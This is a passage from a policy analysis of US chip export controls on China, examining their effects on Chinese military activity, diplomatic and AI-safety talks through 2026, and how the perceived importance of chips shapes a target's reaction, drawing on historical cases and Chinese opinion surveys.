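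A secondary consideration could still tip a close decision. The chip industry probably matters most because it affects whether the United States would intervene. If the United States no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it would have one less reason to defend the island. But that change would come from building factories in Arizona, with or without export controls. It may also be slow, since CFR expected the United States to rely on Taiwan for much of its computing for decades.

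### Have chip controls changed what China's military does?

China has held several large exercises around Taiwan since 2022, and has said they were responses to Taiwanese politics and foreign support for the island. The August 2022 exercises followed Pelosi's visit and came two months before the countrywide chip rule. China held no exercise on that scale for six months after the rule. The next came in April 2023, after Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met the Speaker of the US House in California. Two more came in 2024, the first in May, days after Lai Ching-te succeeded Tsai, and the second in October, after Lai gave a National Day speech that Beijing disliked.

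Relaxing a control did not lead China to show restraint either. Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025. Three weeks later, China held another large exercise around Taiwan, following an American arms package for the island worth about $11 billion.

The closest match in timing between chip controls and Chinese military activity near Taiwan came in December 2024. Within about a week of the new controls of 2 December, China sent out what Taiwan's defence ministry called its largest naval deployment in the region in almost three decades. China gave no public reason, but President Lai's tour of the Pacific is a better explanation than the chip controls. He had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam, Beijing had condemned the tour, and a deployment of that size takes longer than a week to prepare.

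China's longer-term preparations also began too early for the chip rule to have caused them. American military leaders were already telling Congress in 2021 that Xi wanted the armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027.

This evidence rules out a quick reaction better than a slow one. China announces exercises partly to influence Taiwanese voters, so it has good reason to talk about Taiwan's president and none to talk about chips. If the controls had made Xi slightly more willing to use force in 2028, the change would be in secret plans and private conversations, where outsiders might see no sign of it beforehand.

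### When China has broken off talks

Suspended talks are easier to study than military plans because China usually announces its reasons. The table lists the main security-related cases, including three from before the countrywide controls.

| Date | What China stopped or refused | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Military exchanges | US arms sales to Taiwan |
| September 2018 | Talks between the two countries' joint military staffs | US sanctions over China's purchase of Russian weapons |
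| August 2022 | Three military channels, and talks or cooperation on climate, drugs, crime, legal assistance and migration | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| February 2023 | A call with the US defence secretary | The shooting down of the Chinese balloon |
| June 2023 | A meeting of defence ministers in Singapore | US sanctions on China's minister, Li Shangfu, over Russian weapons |
| July 2024 | Talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation | US arms sales to Taiwan |

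Disputes over Taiwan caused half of these cases, including the two most damaging since 2022. In August 2022 China gave up cooperation on climate change, which the United States had tried to keep separate from other disputes. In July 2024 it stopped nuclear talks that had begun only the previous November. The 2010 case suggests that China would have suspended talks because of Taiwan even if the United States had never restricted chips.

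Chips are not among the stated reasons. Talks also resumed soon after major new controls. Biden and Xi restarted climate talks in Bali 38 days after the October 2022 rule, and they restored high-level military contacts in California in November 2023, 29 days after BIS tightened the rule. China probably would not have returned to dialogue at those times if chip controls had been a major obstacle.

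There are exceptions in trade diplomacy. China reportedly refused to discuss trade in 2018 until Washington dealt with the ZTE ban. In October 2025, after the Affiliates Rule, Greer said Beijing had put off a phone call. The ZTE case suggests that a chip ban can interrupt talks when it threatens to destroy a leading company and the talks offer a way to get the ban lifted.

China may also match its response to the kind of grievance. It responds to arms sales by withdrawing from military talks, and to trade restrictions by imposing its own. The table therefore shows that Taiwan is the main threat to security talks, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing cares less about chips than about Taiwan, because China could retaliate over chips through minerals and American companies instead of suspending talks.

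### AI talks under Biden

The chip disputes are more likely to disrupt talks on AI risk than talks on climate or drugs, because the controls restrict the hardware that AI runs on. China might reasonably refuse to discuss AI's dangers with a government that is trying to keep it from having the best AI.

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their November 2023 summit, even though Xi complained there that export controls had seriously harmed China's interests. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week after the Commerce Department revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell some chips to Huawei. China said its delegation protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The American delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

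China objected to the chip controls at the only meeting, so the failure to hold another round is some of the better evidence that the chip dispute has harmed cooperation. It is not conclusive, because a presidential election was approaching and officials on both sides may have seen little point in starting something the next administration could drop. The July 2024 dispute over arms sales had also strained security talks in general.

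Biden and Xi then reached the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI and weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Days earlier, TSMC had stopped supplying some advanced AI chips to Chinese customers on American orders. At the meeting, Xi criticised technology restrictions in general terms and named Taiwan and China's "right to development" as two of four red lines. China retaliated against the December chip controls by banning mineral exports, but it did not withdraw its support for the nuclear statement.

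Neither government had announced any wish to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up any military or commercial advantage by agreeing to the statement. The statement shows that chip controls need not prevent an agreement that requires little of either side, but it is little evidence of whether they would prevent one that required either country to limit its AI development or open it to inspection.

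### AI talks in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Greer said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan. The two governments made progress in September, when they included AI in their trade talks.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Were chips part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Xi criticised export controls |
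| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | China protested against US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear launch decisions | Xi criticised technology restrictions in general |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussion, no agreement | No, according to Greer |
| New York, September 2026 | First AI dialogue within the trade talks | Excluded, according to Greer |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Not in either government's wording on the dialogue |
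| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, including in military decisions according to Bessent | Not in China's official account |

In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China took part anyway, although *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes those controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider trade talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" and did not mention chips. Four days later, MOFCOM confirmed that the AI dialogue had taken place (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

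By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had agreed to the incident channel and to another exchange by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts told CBS that the summit produced no breakthrough but set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

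These arrangements came under more strain in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the 12th over affairs that included one with an alleged Chinese spy, and Congress moved towards tighter chip controls. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. But MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive both the scandal and new controls, partly because China seemed to be taking the risks more seriously. A committee linked to China's internet regulator had just published a report on AI safety that assessed threats in much the same terms as Western researchers use.

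BIS issued its data-centre rule three days after MacCarthy's article appeared, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned three days after that. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is friendly and doesn't mention chips or export controls, but it includes a warning that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions.

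According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that competition over the technology would not affect this. Xinhua's account includes only the general appeal for human control, so the evidence for the military commitment is Bessent's statement.

### Why China stopped raising chips at AI talks

China used AI meetings to complain about chip controls when Biden was president, but the official accounts don't show it doing so in 2026. The simplest explanation is that Washington kept the subject off the agenda and China thought the talks were worth having anyway. China may also have complained without the accounts mentioning it, since official accounts leave things out, especially when both leaders want a summit to look successful. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for the two sides to "address each other's concerns"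 on trade, which could easily include chips.

China's foreign and commerce ministries had condemned the data-centre rule two days before the summit, so Xi had no need to repeat the complaint to Trump in public. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions inside the administration. If she is right, the chip controls gave China an added reason to keep talking, stay close to Trump and seek his help against further restrictions, at least while it hoped that he might overrule the officials behind the controls.

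Excluding chips from the talks also has a drawback for Washington. Aogara worried in 2022 that the controls would leave the United States unable to use chips as leverage for AI safety standards, and the Trump administration chose not to try using them that way. China could accept a hotline without making concessions in exchange for chips.

The controls may do more harm to ambitious proposals. When American AI companies suggested slowing down development in 2026, Beijing called the idea fearmongering, according to Stan. Because Washington is openly trying to keep China behind, China has reason to distrust a plan that would hold every country at its current level. But the United States has also resisted binding limits, an obstacle that lifting the chip controls would not have removed. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day that Xi called for cooperation in Shenzhen, according to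 Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

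## Does it matter how important the target thinks the technology is?

A government that considers a technology vital to its security will suffer more from losing it, but may also find it easier to believe that a rival withheld it for security reasons. Perceived importance can therefore make a chip control more or less provocative. The result depends on how much the target feels the loss, what motive it infers, and what it learns from the control.

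If a country used imported chips only in games consoles, a ban would annoy its companies, and its officials would struggle to think of a security reason for it. If the same chips guided its missiles, a ban would frighten its generals, but they would immediately understand the reason for it. If nobody in its government had ever thought about chips, a ban might make them start thinking about them.

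### How a commercial product becomes a security matter

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for deciding which goods and technologies deserve a government's attention:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that the firms and military branches handling the asset don't take into account. Nationalization is how much of that cost or benefit falls on one country and not its rivals. The three terms are multiplied, so an asset that scores very low on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry units need machine guns, for example, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the externality is close to zero.

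Ding and Dafoe give integrated circuits since 1980 as an example of an asset that scores highly on all three. The externality comes from dependency. Chips are a chokepoint, and a company that buys from the few foreign suppliers doesn't bear all the harm to its country if they stop selling. In the First World War, Germany had this problem with nitrates, which it needed for explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British navy blocked the shipments.

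By this formula, a control can make a chip more strategic without making it more useful. To use invented numbers, suppose officials rate a chip's importance at 0.8 and nationalization at 1, but put the externality at only 0.2 because foreign suppliers have always delivered. The chip scores 0.16. If a ban persuades them that the externality is 0.8, the score rises to 0.64. Ding and Dafoe meant the formula to guide policymakers, not to predict how angry a target will be, but it helps explain why a government might suddenly start spending heavily on a product that its engineers value no more than before.

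Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars developed in the 1990s, describes how such a change happens politically. A leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience cares about, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that it would not normally tolerate. On this view, a chip becomes a security matter when officials persuade their audience that it is one. A foreign ban helps them do so. After October 2022, for example, a Chinese official who had long wanted bigger chip subsidies could point out that even Washington considered the chips a military asset.

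### What motive the target infers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how the technology's importance can affect the target's suspicion. Suppose the target thinks the sender is equally likely to want general containment, meaning to hold back the target's whole economy, or to have a narrow security motive. A sender that wants containment would impose a chip control with probability 0.9, whatever the chips were for.

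If the chips seem purely commercial, a sender with a narrow motive would be unlikely to restrict them. Put that probability at 0.3. After the control, the target's belief in containment is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75 percent.

If the chips seem militarily vital, a sender with a narrow motive would probably restrict them too. With that probability at 0.7, the belief is

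(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 56 percent.

The control on vital chips is weaker evidence of containment because either kind of sender might well have imposed it.

The target still loses more when the chips are vital, so it could end up more alarmed despite being less suspicious. If alarm equals the belief in containment multiplied by the value of the chips, the control on vital chips is less alarming only if the target values them at less than 1.33 times the commercial ones (0.75 ÷ 0.5625). That seems unlikely for something an army depends on. But if alarm depends on how far the belief has risen, which is 25 points for commercial chips and about 6 for vital ones, vital chips could be worth almost four times as much and still cause less alarm. The example therefore doesn't show whether the greater loss outweighs the lower suspicion.

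The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 also depend on what the target thinks the sender believes about the chips, which may differ from the target's own view. A Chinese engineer who knows that most weapons use older chips might see the restricted ones as commercial. But the engineer could still accept that Washington was sincerely worried about military AI, and would then have less reason to conclude that the controls were meant to contain China.

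For the target to believe the reason given for a control, the control also has to be about as narrow as that reason. American officials called their approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. According to CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, people in Chinese chip companies, trade groups and industrial policy circles widely doubted this. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"* predicted that China would find the October 2022 rule deeply provocative however narrowly Washington drew it, because the rule was meant to hold Chinese chipmaking at a fixed level. ChinaTalk also expected Chinese officials to assume that Washington had timed the rule for that month's Communist Party congress, even if it had not. If the target thinks a narrow motive is unlikely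 to produce so broad a rule, the probability it assigns to that motive falls back towards 0.3, even for vital chips.

Finally, a starting belief of 50 percent is probably too low for Beijing. *China 'under siege'* (Yu 2024), a study of Chinese elite opinion, finds that Xi's assessment of the outside world had already darkened considerably between 2021 and 2022. If the target starts at 90 percent, a control on commercial chips raises its belief to 96 percent and a control on vital ones raises it to 92 percent. A government already nearly certain of containment learns little from either control, so any extra anger has to come mainly from losing the chips.

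### Acting early or late

If a sender restricts a technology before the target values it, the target will hardly miss it and may have little reason to retaliate. But the target may also see no security reason for the control, as in the 75 percent case, and start to wonder what it has overlooked. If the sender waits until the target knows the technology's value, the control reveals less about that value and its motive is easier to believe. By then, however, the target feels the loss more and has had years to buy, copy or stockpile the technology.

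The October 2022 rule had some of the disadvantages of both. Because its thresholds were fixed, the loss was small at first and grew later. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, estimated that using Nvidia's slowed-down chips might make it only 10 to 30 percent harder to build the best AI systems. He expected the controls to become "exponentially more effective over time", because chips keep improving and developers keep using more of them. If both the speed of the best chips and the number in a leading data centre doubled every year, a company restricted to the old chips would need four times as many to keep up after one year and 16 times as many after two. China therefore had early notice of a loss it would feel mostly in later years, and its first reaction was a poor guide to how much the rule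 would eventually matter to it.

How much China learned from the rule depends on what it already knew. CSIS places the turning point in Chinese strategic thinking on semiconductors between 2018 and 2022. China had therefore already learned much of what it could from a chip control about depending on American suppliers, through the bans on ZTE and Huawei. It could still learn something about AI chips in particular from the new rule, since BIS published the exact speeds above which it would restrict them.

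A sender can reveal less about which technologies it thinks are important by restricting them quietly. Heim noted that the Dutch government never got round to approving ASML's application to send its machines to China. A delay like that still frustrates the buyer, but the sender doesn't have to publish a list of those technologies.

Even a clear warning may not be enough to make the target act. In the 1930s Germany had more advanced radar than Britain, but as Ding and Dafoe recount, its navy did not tell the air force about it. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. If a foreign government had restricted radar parts in 1935, German leaders might have realised how important their radar was, but they would still have had to make the navy and air force cooperate.

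### Fuel and scrap iron for Japan, 1940–41

The American embargoes on Japan allow a rough comparison because the United States restricted goods of differing importance to Japan within about a year. In July 1940 it restricted high-octane aviation fuel and the best grades of scrap iron. In September, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it banned the export of all scrap iron and steel to Japan. Japan's ambassador called this an unfriendly act. Japan kept buying slightly lower grades of American fuel and pressed the Dutch East Indies to sell it more oil.

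In July 1941, as Japan moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Officials then declined to release money for oil, which cut off roughly four fifths of Japan's supply. The chief of Japan's naval staff told the emperor that reserves would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor just over four months after the freeze.

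The contrast suggests that the target's sense of what it is losing matters a great deal. Roosevelt evidently thought so too. Two days before the freeze, he said that cutting off oil a year earlier would probably have led Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. The narrow security motive was also easy to believe in 1941, since Japan was using the oil to wage war in China. By the logic of the Bayes example, that should have limited Japan's suspicion of wider aims. Japan attacked anyway, so a believable motive may do little to calm a government that thinks it cannot survive the loss.

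But 1941 differed from 1940 in more than oil. The freeze stopped nearly all trade and came on top of the earlier embargoes. The United States also wanted Japan to withdraw from China, which Japan's leaders refused to do. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, they had agreed to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The importance of oil explains the urgency of their decision for war better than it explains their wish to expand.

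Japan already largely understood the value of oil before the embargoes, since its government had adopted a plan in 1937 to make synthetic fuel. It learned from the embargoes that American supplies were unreliable, and it looked for replacements in the territories it later invaded.

### Computers for the Soviet Union

CoCom, the Cold War export control arrangement, began work in 1950, and computers became one of the main items it restricted. The Soviet armed forces knew that computers mattered. In 1961 they used one to guide an experimental interceptor to a ballistic missile in flight. If perceived importance alone determined the target's reaction, computer controls should have caused serious and repeated crises.

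Cold War export controls on technology did not stop the Soviet Union from signing arms agreements with the United States. The Soviet Union bought what it could, obtained some restricted technology illegally, and decided in the late 1960s to base a new family of computers on IBM's designs. It signed its first major nuclear arms agreement with the United States in 1972, while the controls were in force. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, to protest the trials of Soviet dissidents. The two governments still signed another arms agreement eleven months later.

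One explanation is that Soviet leaders were already sure of American hostility, like the government that starts at 90 percent in the Bayes example. Another is that they had never been able to count on American computers, so refusing to sell them took away little they had expected to have. Japan, by contrast, had built its navy around fuel it was used to buying. The Soviet Union could also copy IBM's machines, though the copies came late, and it had strong reasons of its own to avoid a nuclear war.

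The two cases suggest that losing a vital technology causes the most anger when the target has come to rely on it and the loss is sudden. By 2022 China had been buying American chips freely, as Japan had bought oil, and it already suspected that Washington was hostile, as the Soviet Union had. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much of a target's reaction to expect from the technology's importance alone.

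### What Chinese citizens and elites think of the restrictions

Researchers have asked people in China about American technology restrictions, but none of the surveys and experiments below isolates the effect of how important people think the technology is. A study could test this by telling some respondents that a chip is mainly for games and others that it is mainly for weapons, describing the same American ban to both groups, and comparing their answers. The existing studies provide separate evidence on motive, loss and learning.

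Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 Chinese respondents online in July and September 2025 for *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), and 79 percent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. About 44 percent rated "technological blockade and decoupling" a high or very high threat. Its average threat score was 3.28 out of 5, slightly above the situation in the Taiwan Strait (3.23) but below strategic competition with the United States (3.60). Yet only 7.65 percent chose technological competition as the most important factor in relations with the United States, while 52 percent chose economic and trade interests. People may consider a chip ban a serious threat without thinking that it drives the whole relationship.

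*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) provides some evidence on whether being singled out makes a difference. It reports three online surveys in China between 2019 and 2021, each of about 3,000 people, who were younger and better educated than average. Reminding randomly chosen respondents of American trade barriers lowered their support for open trade by between two thirds of a point and nearly a full point on an eleven-point scale. In one survey, some respondents read that the US had raised barriers against all its major partners, and others that it had targeted China in particular. Support averaged 3.64 in one group and 3.50 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap should have been wider if people cared mainly about the motive behind the barriers. However, the experiment concerned tariffs rather than export controls, and many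 respondents probably already knew that China was the main target.

Steinberg and Tan also ran an experiment in their first two surveys in which they reminded some respondents of American restrictions on high-tech products. Those respondents were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. They turned against foreign partners in general, and a chip control might have a similar effect. The trade results are consistent with this, since the wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support. Xi drew a similar conclusion in 2018 when he said that protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach".

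The best evidence on felt loss comes from the 2018 tariffs. Sha (2023), in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, used national surveys from before and during the trade war to compare Chinese regions that traded a lot with the United States with those that traded less. Trust in Americans fell more in the exposed regions, but the difference was small, at 4 to 7 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) for a city more exposed than 90 percent of the others. The effect on nationalism was larger, at 28 to 44 percent of a standard deviation for a similarly exposed province. The trade war hurt some groups of workers more than others, but the groups' political views changed by about the same amount, so people seem to have reacted to their city's losses as well as their own.

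Most households would not notice the effects of a ban on AI chips, so any sense of loss probably comes from the news, where American restrictions in general are prominent. In spring 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,002 people in China what had contributed most to the country's economic outlook. The top answer was US economic restrictions, chosen by 21 percent, just ahead of youth unemployment. The question did not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, report from the same survey that most people still thought international trade was good for the economy and for jobs.

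Only one of these surveys included a direct question about how China should respond to chip restrictions. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, surveyed 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Forty percent preferred restricting rare earth exports, 35 percent preferred investing more in Chinese chips, 21 percent preferred getting around the ban through other countries, and 4 percent preferred negotiating. Zeller and colleagues interpret the preference for rare earth restrictions over investment partly as frustration with the United States. The survey began three days before the Busan deal, so respondents may also have chosen rare earth restrictions because they had just worked. Many respondents wanted to retaliate, but the survey doesn't show whether they would still want to if they thought the chips were trivial.

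Opinion also changes quickly. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy found that average favourability of the United States rose from 1.85 to 2.38 on a five-point scale between its 2024 and 2025 surveys. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports a fall from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. Both can be right, since the Tsinghua researchers finished on 11 September, before the Affiliates Rule and the rare earth dispute. They also had some respondents read news about US-China trade before rating the United States. Those who read negative reports gave it 35 out of 100, those who read nothing gave it 41, and those who read neutral reports gave it 50. If news reports can shift ratings that far, the Chinese government's control over the media gives it some influence over how provocative the public finds a chip ban.

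Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, finds that Chinese pessimism about cooperating with the United States reflects internal factors more than external pressure. He also finds that survey respondents are less emotional than Chinese internet users appear to be, so online reactions may exaggerate public anger about chip controls. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei*, for example, analyses a post with 25 million page views on a question-and-answer site whose commenters are not a random sample.

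Leaders and their advisers matter more than the public, but they don't answer surveys, so Yu relied on their speeches and publications and on private conversations with strategists. In March 2023, five months after the chip rule, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". According to Yu, it was the first time he had openly named the United States as the leader of such an effort. The chip rule may have contributed to the accusation, but so may the war in Ukraine and China's weak economy. Yu concludes that American containment is an important influence on Beijing's policy towards the United States, but that domestic politics, long-term prosperity and national survival matter more. Chips could affect prosperity and survival, so leaders who thought them essential to either would have more reason to react strongly to losing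 access to them.

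## Has China underestimated cutting-edge chips?

Chinese leaders have worried about depending on foreign chips since at least 2014 and have treated the problem as urgent since 2018. There is much less evidence that they saw AI chips as special before 2023. Specialists still disagree about whether Chinese leaders think enormous amounts of computing power could decide China's rivalry with the United States.

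These are separate beliefs. A government can fear losing the chips in its phone networks without caring about AI, or want AI chips for its factories without thinking that the country with the most chips will dominate the world. Judging whether China underestimated chips also requires a standard of comparison. Nobody yet knows how far computing power will determine economic or military strength, so the fairest test is whether Chinese leaders valued chips less than well-informed people elsewhere did at the time.

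### Dependence on foreign chips

China's central government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan the next year. The plan's technical roadmap covered chips and other sectors, and set a goal of replacing imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025.

But the fund was already four years old when the United States cut off ZTE. Officials had identified the weakness but apparently did not expect another government to exploit it so quickly. CSIS argues that the ban turned chips from one of many "nice to have" development goals into an urgent security priority.

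Chinese texts from the following months support this. In July 2018, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, published a series on 35 technologies that China could get only from American, Japanese or European suppliers and would struggle to replace. Seven of them were directly related to chips. That November, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national leaders that to avoid "repeating this disaster", China had to stop relying on imported high-end chips.

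Xi's language became stronger too. In September 2020 he compared the need for home-grown technology to China's nuclear weapons programme, one of the Communist Party's proudest achievements. That July, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued its main chip policy, Document No. 8, which treated imported chipmaking equipment as a temporary necessity. Three American specialists, Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, concluded that the central government had "essentially advocated unlimited support" for chip projects.

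Leaders may have worried more than they admitted in public. After Made in China 2025 caused an international backlash, officials became more secretive about industrial policy. State media removed the phrase "self-reliance" from the international versions of a speech Xi gave in November 2018. Beijing's silence about a technology is therefore only weak evidence that it considers the technology unimportant.

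Companies' actions are better evidence than speeches because they cost the companies money. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) describes how the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the project full-time. YMTC was preparing for US export controls, though no significant one applied to it until three years later.

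### AI chips before and after ChatGPT

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. It listed high-end chips among the areas where China lagged, but gave far more space to research, data and applications.

Chinese specialists were blunter about the importance of chips. In a 2018 report on AI chips, Tsinghua University called them the "one and only physical basis" of the industry's rapid growth and summed up the point as "No chip, no AI". American and European governments paid chips little attention at the time. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) notes that a 2016 White House report mentioned more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress, and that most other Western reports did much the same. The State Council's brief treatment of chips in 2017 was therefore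 normal for the time, and the Tsinghua report recognised their importance earlier than most.

Huawei also moved early, launching the Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre AI chip, in mid-2019. Nvidia did not sell an AI chip of that generation until 2020. TSMC manufactured the Ascend, so the American restrictions of 2020 cut off Huawei's supply.

But a university report and one company's product do not show what national leaders thought. Xi's 2018 and 2020 speeches were about core technologies in general, and Document No. 8 was about the whole chip industry. Neither gives much reason to think Beijing saw AI chips as a special category before Washington did.

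The main evidence that China underestimated cutting-edge chips is its reaction to the US export controls of October 2022. CSIS reports that Chinese leaders expected harsher controls but were clearly surprised by the timing, breadth and sophistication of the new rules. That surprise doesn't prove they underestimated the chips, because they may have understood how important AI chips were but misjudged how far Washington would go, especially since earlier controls had targeted particular firms and military users.

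Their reaction to ChatGPT is more revealing. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the chip rule. Sihao Huang, a chip policy researcher at the American think tank RAND, was living in Beijing at the time and told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 that policymakers there were "scrambling to react" and changing their chip policies. If they had already understood how much large language models would increase demand for computing power, they would have had less to change. Many Western officials and companies were unprepared too. But the American officials who wrote the October rule acted before ChatGPT appeared, and they seem to have understood the importance of computing power earlier than their Chinese counterparts.

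China's first response to the rule may have been mild partly because officials had to judge the loss before ChatGPT made its size obvious. China's first economic penalties all came after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with this explanation. But China's wish to keep the Netherlands and Japan from joining the controls explains the delay at least as well, so low awareness of AI was probably a secondary cause.

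### How much China spends and how many chips it has

American companies spend far more on AI computing than Chinese ones. The table gives some recent figures.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in place at the end of 2025, as projected earlier | 4.6 million | 14.3 million |
| Planned spending on AI infrastructure | Alibaba: at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI over three years from 2025 | Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle: more than $450 billion in 2026 alone |
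| Output of new AI chips in 2026 | Huawei: about 750,000 of its newest chips | More than 100 times the computing capacity of those Huawei chips |

The chip counts come from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the American spending forecast from Allen, and the output figures from Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). Alibaba announced its spending plan in February 2025. The plan averages about $18 billion a year, a fifth of the average for the five American companies.

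China's total of 4.6 million chips is probably too high. Almost three fifths of them were weakened Nvidia chips, and CSIS assumed in its projection that Nvidia would keep delivering the H20 through 2025. First Washington and then Beijing obstructed those deliveries. The gap in computing power is also wider than the gap in chip numbers, because the American chips are faster on average.

Low spending would be evidence of underestimation if Chinese companies could have bought more chips and chose not to, but their executives say otherwise. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they have to use weaker chips. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in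 Tencent's cloud business, said the company's most severe problem was its limited chips and computing resources. Allen, who quotes both, thinks it possible and perhaps likely that China would have built the first million-chip data centre if the Biden administration had not restricted exports.

Shortages have also affected what Chinese researchers try to build. According to Huang, a start-up from Tsinghua had a paper accepted on a method very similar to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, two months before Sora appeared. The start-up's researchers said they had not built such a system themselves because they had prioritized images, which needed less computing power.

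Executives' orders are stronger evidence than what they say, because they have a motive to blame chip shortages for their companies' weaknesses. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering letting companies buy up to 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had asked for. Chinese AI companies clearly value the chips, so if anyone in China has undervalued them, it is more likely the government.

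CSIS cites an official target that at first looks like strong evidence that China underestimated cutting-edge chips. In its plan for a national computing network, launched in 2022, China aimed for just over 300 exaflops by 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) CSIS calculates that five American AI companies already had about 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, roughly thirty times China's target.

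But the two numbers are probably not comparable. CSIS counts each of the American companies' Nvidia H100s as 4 petaflops, its speed on very low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, China's target of 300 exaflops equals only 75,000 H100s, yet CSIS estimates that Chinese companies bought 790,000 Nvidia A800s and H800s before the United States banned those chips in 2023. The target must therefore use a stricter measure of speed or leave out most of the country's chips. CSIS also suspects that China may have deliberately set a modest public target to avoid alarming Washington.

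Spending less than American companies is a mistake only if the American companies are right to spend so much. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts that they are, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang argues that heavy investment in AI, especially in the United States, has made software developers and data-centre operators more productive but has done little for other industries.

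### Why Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia chips

China's government discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and then held back the H200 for much of 2026, which seems odd if the country is so short of computing power. But the interference is a reason to doubt that officials underestimate the chips, because a government that thought they mattered little would have had little reason to restrict what companies bought.

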